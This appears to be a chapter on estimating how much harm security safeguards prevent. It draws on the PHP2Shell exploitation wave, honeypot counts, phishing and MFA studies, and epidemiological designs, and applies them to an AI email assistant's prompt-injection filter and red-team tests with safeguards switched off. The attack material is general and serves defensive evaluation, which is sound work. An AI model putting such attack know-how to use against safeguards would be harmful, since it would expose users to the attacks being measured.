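A random audit would avoid the first of these problems. If a company thoroughly checked 10,000 accounts chosen at random and found two planning attacks, it could estimate that 20,000 of its 100 million accounts were doing so. With only two cases, the range would run from about 2,400 to 72,000, but the estimate would not rise just because the company had hired more investigators. The audit would have to be large to be of much use, and customers might object to it.

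### The PHP2Shell flaws

In October 2026, an unusual amount of data on attempted attacks became public at once because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif found a way to exploit them with help from AI, and told the foundation that maintains PHP.

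Word got out before the foundation released its patches on 21 October. Organisations around the world rushed to install them, as Kerner (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell explained*, and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline.

Several organisations were counting the attacks. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the following day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Other organisations ran *honeypots*, decoy servers that exist only to record attacks.

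| Who counted | Period | Attempts | Source addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | To 22 October | Millions | Not given |
| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab | To 26 October | Over 50,000 | Over 600 |
| GreyNoise | 21 to 28 October | 209,276 | 414 |
| OffSeq | First 48 hours | Not given as a total | 9 |

The Delft figures come from SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The last two rows come from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) and OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

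GreyNoise recorded four times as many attempts as Delft but from fewer addresses, so which of them saw more depends on whether one counts attempts or addresses. GreyNoise averaged about 500 attempts per address. One address sent OffSeq's decoys 269 requests, which someone could count as 269 attempts or as one. The organisations also recorded different start dates. Amazon saw the first attempts on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), but the first reached OffSeq's decoys on 20 October and GreyNoise's on 21 October. None of these totals is an estimate of the number of attacks worldwide.

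Not everyone who sent a request was trying to do harm, and a log of blocked requests can't easily separate curious researchers from attackers who failed at the first step. GreyNoise classed another 30,163 sessions as reconnaissance, after excluding sources it knew to be benign. SC Media UK quotes Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr describing an entire industry spending its AI budget on PHP2Shell, and some of that work must have involved sending test requests.

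### What decoys can and cannot show

Decoys are better at showing intent. Few people have an innocent reason to attack a server that does nothing, and what attackers send shows how far they meant to go. Of the about 600 addresses that Delft recorded, 171 went beyond probing and sent code, including programs that install malware. Researchers also linked some attempts to the operators of a Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*.

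It is harder to tell whether attackers could have broken in, because many decoys only imitate vulnerable software. OffSeq's decoys were imitations, so no attack could have broken into them. Other decoys run the vulnerable software itself. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded attackers gaining control of unpatched decoys 35 times. Karimi had configured them to make the attack easy, so the result proves that working attacks existed but not that they would succeed on an ordinary website.

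By 28 October, attackers had broken into GreyNoise's vulnerable decoys only twice, both times from the same address. The intruder made the machine contact an outside server and then wait for five seconds, apparently to check that the method worked. Dividing these two successes by the 209,276 attempts would not give a valid success rate, because the attempts were against all of GreyNoise's decoys and only the vulnerable ones could be broken into.

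An undefended decoy can show roughly how often attacks succeed without a defence, but not how often they succeed against one. Judging the defence requires both rates. If most attacks fail on unpatched machines, their failure on patched ones can't be credited to patching.

### Did patching prevent a disaster?

On 26 October there were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an intrusion at a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the claim two days later. Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

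The lack of damage may be because people patched in time, or because the flaws were hard to exploit. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, told Politico that officials had expected attackers to move much faster. The security practitioner Sanabria found that none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work, and that the two companies with working ones, Calif and Trail of Bits, had not released them.

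The evidence favours the second explanation for the first week or so. Attackers had little success even against unpatched machines, and there were plenty of those to attack. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reports that over 22.6 million potentially affected systems were still exposed to the internet on 30 October. Some of these may have been safe, but if a reliable attack program had been public, attackers would probably have compromised many websites.

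The patching was still useful because it permanently reduced what later attackers could reach, and the difficulty of the attack gave defenders time to do it. Keeping the working programs secret was also a defence, and it may have prevented more harm in October than the patches did. An analyst who asks only whether patching worked would miss this effect.

A third possibility is that more attacks succeeded than anyone reported. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 29 October 2026) described a suspected Chinese campaign that the security company Dream had uncovered. The attacker had used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 by software version and country, and broken into 24. (Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) gives 25.) On 22 of the 24, the attacker only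 left a hidden program for later access, so the owners may not have noticed. Dream learned of the break-ins by recovering the attacker's own files.

The campaign also reveals a weakness in decoys, because an attacker who picks targets from a list of particular firewalls is unlikely to touch a decoy that imitates an ordinary website. Decoys mostly record people who attack everything they can find, and these are often the least skilled. Analysts judging the danger from GreyNoise's data alone would have concluded that almost no attacks worked, even though this attacker was succeeding against one target in ten.

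### From attempts to prevented harm

A count of attempted attacks is more useful when someone has measured how many of them would succeed. Companies can measure this with *penetration tests*, in which they authorise people to attack their systems. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use AI test scores in a similar way, as "quasi-actuarial data", because AI changes too fast for records of past losses to be a reliable guide.

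The calculation needs three numbers. Let T be the number of serious attacks, w the share that succeed with the safeguard switched off, and s the share that succeed with it on. Then

harm without the safeguard = T × w

harm with the safeguard = T × s

blocked share = 1 − s/w

The first quantity is A, the number of attempts. A is smaller than T because some attacks would fail even with the safeguard off, and the blocked share must exclude them.

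Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that reads customers' email, and its filter flags 40,000 suspicious messages in a year. Staff read a random sample of 400 and judge that 40 are serious attacks and the rest are spam, jokes or harmless probes. That suggests about 4,000 of the flagged messages are serious attacks. Testers then write 500 realistic attacks and send them to a copy of the assistant twice; 300 succeed with the safeguards off and 15 succeed with them on.

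| | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks (T) | 4,000 | 3,000 to 5,300 |
| Success rate with safeguards off (w) | 60% | 56% to 64% |
| Success rate with safeguards on (s) | 3% | 1.8% to 4.9% |
| Harmful attacks without safeguards (T × w) | 2,400 | 1,700 to 3,400 |
| Harmful attacks with safeguards (T × s) | 120 | 50 to 260 |

The safeguards block 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked (1 − 15/300) and prevent about 2,280 harmful attacks a year. The first three ranges are 95% intervals that allow for chance in the samples. The last two combine the extremes of the others, so they are somewhat wider than 95% intervals would be.

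Working backwards from recorded harms requires a very precise figure for the blocked share, but counting attempts does not. In this example, if the success rate with safeguards on were 0.3% instead of 3%, the underlying risk would still be 2,400 attacks and the number prevented would rise only from 2,280 to 2,388, but the residual risk would fall from 120 to 12. Attempt counts are therefore a better guide to underlying risk than to residual risk, while a good log of harms is a better guide to residual risk.

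The company can also compare the estimate of 120 with its own incident log. If the log contains six successful attacks, either the company notices only 5% of successful attacks or real attackers are much less successful than its testers. Investigating a random sample of the assistant's actions could help show which is true.

The count of 4,000 includes only messages that the filter flagged, so it omits attacks the filter did not recognise. The missed attacks matter most because they are the most likely to get through. The testers can partly correct for this, since they know what they sent. If the filter flagged only 400 of their 500 attacks, the true number of serious attacks is probably nearer 5,000 than 4,000. This assumes that real attacks are as easy to recognise as the testers' attacks.

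### Why test results can mislead

The ranges in the table cover only sampling error. A larger error can come from testing with the wrong attacks. A company that tested its unpatched web servers in late October with the public PHP2Shell programs would have found that almost none of the programs worked, and might have put off patching. Trail of Bits had a private version, which its head described as "production-grade" and said worked on standard server configurations. A test with that version would have greatly exaggerated what a typical criminal could do. The attacker in the firewall campaign, who had a custom program for one product, was somewhere between these two extremes.

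Separate success rates for different kinds of attacker are therefore more informative than a single average. If 3,990 of the company's 4,000 attacks are crude and 1% of them succeed, while ten are expert and half succeed, about 40 crude attacks and five expert ones will get through. The five expert attacks may do most of the damage but hardly change the average.

If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who tries 30 times has a 60% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.97^30). A safeguard that blocks 97% of attempts may therefore stop fewer than half of the attackers who persist. In practice the chances are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and reuse methods that work. Both of the early break-ins at GreyNoise came from one address, and one attacker was behind all 24 firewall break-ins. The true number of successes in a year could be much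 further from 120 than the table suggests.

Test results also go out of date. A month after the PHP patches, researchers described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). A server that had passed a test in October might have failed one in November. AI may make test results go out of date even sooner. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year, and both attackers and defenders can use these agents.

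Neither the log nor the test includes people the safeguards deterred, so the estimate of 2,400 harmful attacks is too low if removing the safeguards would attract more attackers.

### Foiled terrorist plots

Terrorism researchers have the same difficulty with attacks that the police prevent, and their sources count these attacks differently. The Global Terrorism Database includes attacks that failed, such as a bomb that didn't explode, but leaves out plots that nobody had begun to carry out. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counts completed, failed and foiled attacks in its annual report. If the police start arresting plotters earlier, the count in the Global Terrorism Database can fall while Europol's total stays the same.

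Counting foiled plots raises the question of how many would have succeeded. In 2006, British police arrested a group of men who were preparing liquid explosives disguised as soft drinks, which prosecutors said were meant to bring down airliners over the Atlantic. Even in a case this serious, the defendants claimed to be planning a publicity stunt, and the first jury could not agree on whether they had intended to target aircraft. In 2009, a second jury convicted three of them of conspiring to do so.

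Other plots might not have existed without the police. In 2009, the FBI arrested four men from Newburgh, New York, who had placed what they thought were bombs outside synagogues. An FBI informant had suggested targets, offered money and supplied the fake bombs. In 2023, the judge who had sentenced the men ordered the release of three of them and wrote that the real lead conspirator was the United States. Defenders of such operations argue that someone willing to plant a bomb for an informant might also have planted one for a real terrorist.

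Estimates of how well the police are doing depend heavily on what share of foiled plots would have succeeded. Suppose a country suffers five attacks in a decade and foils 20 plots. If a tenth of the plots would have succeeded, the police prevented two attacks out of seven, or 29%. If four-fifths would have succeeded, they prevented 16 out of 21, or 76%. Nobody can rerun the plots without the police to see which is right. An AI company can do the equivalent by running the same attack on a copy of its system with the safeguards off.

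An informant who supplies a bomb is like a decoy set up to be easy to attack. Both reveal what a person is willing to do, but because they also provide some of the means, they don't show what that person could have done alone. A count of foiled plots is more informative if it records how far each had got before the police became involved, such as whether the plotters had chosen a target and obtained a working weapon. AI companies could publish the same kind of detail about the accounts they ban, separating people who only asked for an attack program from those who had started using a working one.

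## What would have happened without the defence?

Testers can repeat an attack with the safeguards off, but no one can rerun a year of real attacks that way. The nearest equivalent is to compare similar people or organisations at a time when only some of them have the defence.

A defence's *effectiveness* is the proportion by which it lowers the rate of harm:

effectiveness = 1 − (rate with the defence / rate without it)

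If companies with a filter have 2 incidents per million conversations and companies without it have 10, the filter seems to be 80% effective. But this equals the blocked share, b, only if the two groups are alike in other ways. For logged incidents,

rate with / rate without = (1 − b) × (a₁/a₀) × (r₁/r₀)

where a is the number of attempts per unit of use, r is the recorded share, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the defended and undefended groups. The last two ratios both have to be 1. The first of them is wrong if careful organisations adopt defences before careless ones, or if attackers move to undefended targets. The second is wrong if defended systems also detect more of the harm that gets through.

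### Random assignment

If a defence is assigned at random, the groups with and without it should have similar proportions of careful and careless people. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report an experiment of this kind at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Phishing emails trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. For eight months in 2023, the centre sent 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month. The employees were randomly assigned to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, while in the control group they saw only an error message.

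Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups, so the training was about 12% effective.

Which email people received mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. An employer who sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June would have seen clicks fall sharply and might have credited the training. The control group rules out this mistake because it received the same emails.

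Random assignment makes a fair comparison possible only between everyone who was offered the defence and everyone who wasn't. Employees who completed the interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but fewer than a quarter of those who saw a training page finished it, and over half of the visits lasted under ten seconds. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway.

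No published randomised trial seems to measure an AI safeguard's effect on real incidents. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appear while people use a chatbot, but it had only 45 participants and measured their awareness and behaviour rather than incidents. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is about how AI affects human performance. AI companies can easily assign features to users at random, so some may have run trials of safeguards without publishing the results.

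### Staggered introduction

Organisations often introduce a defence in stages, and those still waiting for it can serve as a control group. npm, which distributes packages of JavaScript code, introduced *two-factor authentication* (2FA) this way, requiring a second proof of identity besides a password. According to GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022), the maintainers of the 100 most-used packages had to use 2FA from 1 February 2022, and those of the top 500 were due to follow on 31 May. For the four months in between, most of the second group did not have to use it.

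The order was not random, and the most popular packages are probably the most attractive to attackers. Analysts can partly allow for this by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose a provider gives a filter to 50 high-risk companies in January and to 50 others in July:

| | Incidents, July to December | Incidents, January to June |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 companies (filter from January) | 40 | 30 |
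| Other 50 companies (no filter yet) | 20 | 30 |

If the first group's incidents would have risen by half without the filter, as the other group's did, it would have had 60 from January to June instead of 30. In that case, the filter prevented 30 incidents and is 50% effective. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Comparing the groups only in January to June would make the filter seem useless, because both had 30 incidents, while looking only at the first group would show a fall of just a quarter.

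The answer depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the filter. If attackers were losing interest in the high-risk companies anyway, we would wrongly attribute their departure to the filter. Randomising the order in which companies get the filter would make the assumption much safer, and they would all still have it by July.

Sometimes the comparison group is a different service. *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) finds that, among code registries that run their own accounts, only PyPI, which serves Python programmers, has made 2FA mandatory for every account. The requirement began on 1 January 2024. A researcher could compare how account hijackings changed at PyPI and at the other registries.

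### Before and after, with a control group

An *interrupted time series* tracks a count before and after a defence arrives, and extends the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without it. This estimate can be wrong if something else changed in the same month. By the end of 2021, Google had switched on two-step verification for 150 million accounts, and *Simple But Not Secure* (2024) repeats a report that account thefts fell by 50%. Interpreting that fall requires knowing how thefts changed over the same period among users whom Google had not enrolled.

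Three Canadian banks provided a better comparison. Between March 2021 and February 2022, one made 2FA mandatory and two made it optional. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Two-Factor Authentication (2FA) in Mitigating Account Takeover Fraud* (2026), Kamar and colleagues counted compromised accounts using data from illicit online markets, so the counts didn't depend on how willing each bank was to report thefts. They report that compromised accounts fell significantly at the bank with mandatory 2FA but not at the other two. However, only one bank was in the mandatory group, so anything else it did at the time could explain part of the result.

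This design can also measure deterrence, which leaves no blocked attempts to count. "Booters" are websites that charge a few dollars to knock someone else's website or home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) recounts that attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, and the effect vanished soon after they stopped.

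Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 booter web addresses, and attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, and attack volumes recovered within about six weeks. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had little effect. Anyone who stopped measuring the first wave after a month would have concluded that it had clearly worked. Police often time these operations for Christmas, when online gaming and attacks both increase, so comparing December with November would understate a seizure's effect.

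### Comparing those who chose a defence

Most evidence on security defences comes from comparing people who adopted one with people who did not. Meyer, Burt and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, did this for the company's business accounts in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023). Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires two or more proofs of identity. They estimated that attackers compromised 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it over five months in 2022. By the formula epidemiologists use for vaccines, MFA was 99.22% effective.

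Differences in detection could have badly distorted this result. Specialists who reviewed a sample of suspicious activity confirmed 15,195 compromised accounts without MFA and 1,525 with it. The two groups were similar in size, with roughly 700 million accounts without MFA and 750 million with it, so MFA would appear about 91% effective from the confirmed cases alone. But Meyer and colleagues estimated that the reviewers had found 2.6% of the compromises among accounts with MFA and only 0.2% of those among accounts without it. Correcting for this reduced the estimated share of attacks that got past MFA from about 9% to 0.8%. The result therefore depends heavily on these two percentages, and the paper explains only briefly how the researchers obtained them.

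Correcting for detection doesn't make the two groups alike, because organisations that require MFA probably take other sensible precautions too. Meyer and colleagues therefore also looked at 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had the right password and tried to use it. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks. Other precautions are a much less plausible explanation for this result, since the attackers already had the password. The result is closer to a direct measurement of b, although some of the attackers might have failed for other reasons.

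Insurers' records give a very different impression. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies of security measures, several of them based on insurance claims. Claims are useful evidence because a company has a financial reason to tell its insurer about a loss. The insurance broker Marsh had compared claims with companies' answers to a questionnaire on eleven measures. Companies that had "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Companies with MFA were 1.44 times less likely to make one, a reduction of about 31% and the smallest for any of the eleven measures.

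Both results could be right, because one is about accounts and the other is about companies. Suppose a company has 500 accounts, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, and MFA cuts this to 0.01%. With no MFA, the chance that attackers get into at least one account is 99%. With MFA on every account, it is 5%. If the company forgets to enable MFA on 50 accounts, it is 42%. A defence that is 99% effective for an account is then about 58% effective for the company. Some attackers also get in without stealing a password.

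Companies that adopt a defence may already differ from those that don't. In the review, among companies hit by ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), 69% of those with MFA paid, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA does nothing to restore locked files, so the companies that had it were probably better prepared in general. Payment here is what epidemiologists call a *negative control*, an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. If the treated group does better on it anyway, the groups were different from the start.

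The bias can also make defences look worse than they are. Financial firms invest heavily in defences but still suffer many attacks, because criminals prefer targets with money. A simple comparison with other firms could suggest that defences attract attacks.

### The screening method

All these designs require data on people who were not harmed, but the *screening method*, which epidemiologists first used in 1980, requires only the cases and the share of the population that has the defence.

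Suppose 80% of an AI system's deployments have a filter, and 40% of logged incidents fall on those deployments. Out of 100 incidents, 60 happened in the undefended fifth. If the other four-fifths had suffered incidents at the same rate, they would have had 4 × 60 = 240, but they had 40. As a formula,

effectiveness = 1 − [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

where c is the share of incidents that fall on defended deployments and p is the share of deployments that are defended. Here it gives 1 − (0.4/0.6) × (0.2/0.8), or about 83%. With no filter anywhere, the database would have logged about 300 incidents (240 + 60) instead of 100, so the filter prevented about 200 that would have been logged. To estimate all the incidents it prevented, an analyst would also have to correct for those that go unrecorded.

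"Most victims were protected" can therefore be a misleading headline. If 99% of deployments had the same filter, about 94% of incidents would fall on defended ones, because so few deployments would lack it. At such high coverage, a small error in the coverage figure also changes the estimate a lot. If the true coverage were 98%, the same incidents would imply that the filter was only about two-thirds effective. The method fails at 100% coverage, so it can't be used for safeguards that a company builds into a model for every user at once.

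Germany used the method to monitor Covid-19 vaccines from July 2021 to March 2023, because privacy rules prevented researchers from linking case records to vaccination records. *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness* (Perumal, Schönfeld and Wichmann, 2024) reports that the results were generally similar to those of slower, more expensive studies. But vaccinated people were more likely to get tested. When compulsory testing ended for most people in summer 2022, this difference grew and the vaccines' apparent effectiveness against mild illness fell sharply. The researchers stopped publishing that figure and concentrated on severe illness, because hospitals tested every patient on admission. AI researchers could similarly restrict the comparison to incidents serious enough to come to light with or without the defence.

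Who adopts the defence matters just as much. Suppose the companies with the filter are more careful, and would have had half as many incidents per deployment as the others even without it. They would then have had 120 incidents without the filter instead of 240, so it prevented 80 incidents rather than 200, and its effectiveness is 67% rather than 83%. If the companies at greatest risk adopted the filter first, we would underestimate its effectiveness instead. German doctors vaccinated vulnerable people first, and Perumal and colleagues think this made boosters look less effective among younger adults than they were.

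The standard remedy is to compare like with like, such as large banks with other large banks, and then combine the results. This works only for recorded differences. The German data could be split only into broad age groups, and Perumal and colleagues recommend treating the results as "rough guidance only".

### What an incident database would have to record

The screening method would only work if an AI incident database recorded whether the defence was present in each case. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the AIID and AIM do not contain activity logs, system details or information about the tools an agent used. News articles rarely mention these details. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

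"Present" is also ambiguous. A safeguard can be installed but switched off, out of date or not applied to the task in question, like OpenAI's monitoring software before the Hugging Face breach. Road safety researchers have the same difficulty with automatic emergency braking. They know which cars have it, but WardsAuto reports that they deferred studying whether it was active in a given crash.

A database should record both whether the defence was installed and whether it was running. Analysts can use the first to estimate how much protection an organisation gets when it buys the defence, including the days when it doesn't work, and the second to estimate how well the technology works when it is on. They must define "defended" the same way for coverage as for incidents, or the formula will compare different groups of systems. They also need to know why a defence was off. If an attacker disabled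 the filter and the database lists the system as undefended, the filter will look more effective than it is, because its failure will be counted as an incident on a system without one.

Errors in this field can be large. *Tick-borne encephalitis vaccine effectiveness and barriers to vaccination in Germany* reports that routine records listed 32% of vaccinated patients as unvaccinated. If an incident database likewise listed 32% of defended incidents as undefended, the true number of defended incidents would be about 59 instead of the 40 listed, and the filter's effectiveness would be 64% instead of 83%.

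Coverage should be measured by share of conversations where possible. If the 80% of deployments that have the filter handle 95% of all conversations, the same 40 incidents imply an effectiveness of about 96%. Only the companies that supply or run the systems are likely to know what share of conversations the filter covers.

### The test-negative design

Epidemiologists have a way to deal with differences in who seeks help. In the *test-negative design*, they study only patients who went to a clinic with similar symptoms, such as fever and a cough, and were tested for flu. Those who test positive are the cases, and those who turn out to have something else are the controls. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* gives the calculation:

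effectiveness = 1 − (odds of vaccination among positives / odds of vaccination among negatives)

The odds are the number vaccinated divided by the number unvaccinated. People who rarely see a doctor are missing from both groups, which reduces the distortion they would otherwise cause (Ozasa and Fukushima, 2019, *Test-Negative Design Reduces Confounding by Healthcare-Seeking Attitude in Case-Control Studies*).

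An AI version could start with complaints that an email assistant did something its user didn't ask for. Investigators would work out the cause of each one. Prompt injections would be the cases, and faults that a prompt-injection filter can't affect, such as a calendar error, would be the controls:

| | With the filter | Without the filter | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections | 16 | 24 | 0.67 |
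| Unrelated faults | 128 | 32 | 4.00 |

The filter's effectiveness is 1 − 0.67/4, or 83%. If companies with the filter also have better logs and notice twice as many problems of every kind, the first column becomes 32 and 256 and the odds become 1.33 and 8, but the estimate is still 83%. The screening method would wrongly estimate 67% from the same 56 prompt injections and 80% coverage.

This works only if better detection applies equally to both kinds of problem. A company that bought the filter because it worries about prompt injection may look harder for prompt injection than for other problems. The filter must also not affect the controls. If it sometimes garbles harmless emails and causes extra complaints, the count in the second row of the "with" column rises and the filter looks better than it is.

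Car safety researchers use a similar design. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, and found that automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Researchers can do without mileage for every car by using the number of times a group of cars is hit from behind to estimate how much those cars are driven, since a car's own brake should do little to prevent such crashes. When MITRE (2025) later checked this against actual mileage, cars with automatic braking were hit from behind as often per mile as other cars, or somewhat less often. If the brake caused any of that reduction, this method slightly understates how well the brake works.

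### When attackers move to undefended targets

A vaccine doesn't send a virus looking for somebody else, but a burglar who finds one house locked may try the next. Suppose 100 companies face 1,000 attacks a year between them, ten each, and every attack succeeds. Half of the companies then adopt a defence that blocks 80% of attacks:

| | No defence | Half defended, attackers stay | Half defended, attackers move |
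|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the defended half | | 500 | 250 |
| Harms in the defended half | | 100 | 50 |
| Harms in the undefended half | | 500 | 750 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |
| Apparent effectiveness | | 80% | 93% |
| Harms apparently prevented | | 400 | 700 |
| Harms actually prevented | | 400 | 200 |

In the last column, half of the attacks on defended companies have moved to undefended ones. The defence looks better than before, although it now prevents half as much harm. Each attack that moves counts in its favour twice, once by leaving the defended group and once by arriving in the control group. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the attackers move afterwards.

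The 93% is still the right figure for a single company. A defended company suffers one harm a year and an undefended one suffers 15, so a company that dropped its defence could expect about 15. A government should care about the total, which fell by only 20%. If all 100 companies adopted the defence, attackers would have no undefended companies to target, and the total would fall by 80%.

Defences can also help people who don't have them, as when Italy benefited from other countries' Y2K repairs. The control group then does better than it would if nobody had the defence, so the comparison understates the defence's effect.

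Researchers can look for both effects by assigning defences by group instead of by individual. For example, they could give a filter to most companies in some randomly chosen industries and to few in others, then compare the undefended companies in each set to see whether attacks had moved to those in the first. This fails if attackers switch industries, which attackers who take any target they can find are likely to do.

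### Is it right to withhold a safeguard?

A trial that measures how much harm a safeguard prevents has to let some harm happen. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, and a new safeguard would halve this. A year-long trial would need about 4.7 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. About 47 people in the control group would be seriously harmed, and the safeguard would have spared about half of them.

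Withholding a safeguard at random is hard to defend if experts already have good reason to think it works. In their *Protocol for a phase 3 trial to evaluate the effectiveness and safety* of an Ebola vaccine, researchers planning a study during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo wrote that they considered a randomised trial neither feasible nor ethical in the circumstances, which included civil instability. They chose a test-negative design instead, noting that it had given similar results to randomised trials for flu and rotavirus vaccines.

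Withholding a safeguard is easier to justify when nobody knows whether it helps. Several earlier studies had found that phishing training worked, but the largest had found no benefit and some evidence of harm. The emails at UC San Diego Health were fake, so a click did no damage. Employees knew that such tests took place, though not when, and the centre assured them that their results would not affect their jobs. The finding that training achieved little could save many organisations time and money. Refusing to run trials can also do harm, because people may go on relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

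When a company can't give a safeguard to everyone at once, it can choose the order by lottery without withholding protection it could have provided. It can also compare a new safeguard with the existing one so that nobody goes unprotected, though this measures only the difference between the two. Either kind of trial should have a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

For chatbots, researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by simulating the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) took simulated mental health conversations in which a chatbot's replies had become worrying, replaced the first worrying reply with a safer one, and let the chatbot continue. Its next reply was significantly less worrying than in the unchanged version. Both versions shared the same history up to the replaced reply, so differences between users can't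 explain the result. Because the users were simulated, the experiment put no real person at risk, but it also can't show how many real people a safer reply would protect.

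## What can be concluded when no incident has been recorded?

Trials, staggered introductions and the screening method all need incidents to compare. For a few of the dangers that worry experts most, none have been recorded. An empty record still contains some information, and statisticians have a simple rule for working out how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose people have used a system n times without an incident. If each use independently has the same chance p of causing harm, the chance of no incidents is (1 − p)^n. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n and lower when p is higher, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper limit on p.

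*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves. After 100 operations without a particular complication, the upper limit on its rate is 3%. The rule is accurate for more than 30 operations.

An incident database needs a further correction, because it misses some harms. If r is the recorded share,

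upper limit = 3 / (n × r)

After a million uses with no recorded incident, the rate of harm could be as high as 3 per million if the database records every harm, or 60 per million if it records 5% of them. Without a known lower limit on r, the share of harms recorded, the absence of records puts no useful upper limit on the rate.

The uses must also be independent. Suppose the million uses are spread over 1,000 companies, and harm depends only on how each company sets the system up. A bad set-up causes harm almost at once and a good one never does. The record then amounts to 1,000 trials, and the limit is 3 companies in 1,000, however many times each company has used the system.

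The limit is not an estimate of the rate, since a system that harms one user in a billion would also be expected to have a million clean uses. Anyone who budgets as though the limit were the rate will spend too much on dangers with short records. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. If the previous version of a system had 2 incidents in 500,000 uses and the new one has had none in a million, the combined rate is 2 in 1.5 million, or about 1.3 per million. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two versions are alike.

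*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that estimates also become more cautious when analysts combine several limits. Suppose two independent safeguards have each passed 1,000 tests, so the 95% upper limit on each one's failure rate is 3 in 1,000. Multiplying the limits gives 9 in a million for both failing together. But if both true rates were at their limits, the chance of both safeguards passing every test would be 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so the combined limit is much more pessimistic than the usual 95% standard.

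### Defences and new models

The rule of three gives a limit on residual risk. If a defence was active throughout, the log says much less about attempts, because harm occurs only in the fraction (1 − b) that the defence fails to block. The limit on attempts is 3 / (n × r × (1 − b)). For a million uses and a recorded share of 5%:

| Blocked share (b) | Upper limit on attempts per million uses |
|---|---|
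| 0 | 60 |
| 95% | 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 60,000 |

In the last row, the log could still be empty even if about one use in 17 were an attempt that would have caused harm without the defence. If nobody has measured b, an empty log places no upper limit on the underlying risk.

The rule also assumes that the future resembles the past. A surgeon's next patient is probably much like the last hundred, but a new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't. If a harm requires one of those new abilities, it could not have occurred in any of the earlier uses, so n for that harm is zero.

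For the same reason, billions of conversations about homework are almost no evidence about whether AI systems help people build biological weapons. The relevant sample size is the number of people who wanted to build such a weapon, asked an AI system for help and had the means to act on the answer. If there had been 50 of them and none had succeeded, the upper limit on each person's chance of success would be 6%, so the lack of successes would not be very reassuring.

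### How nuclear regulators learn from accidents that didn't happen

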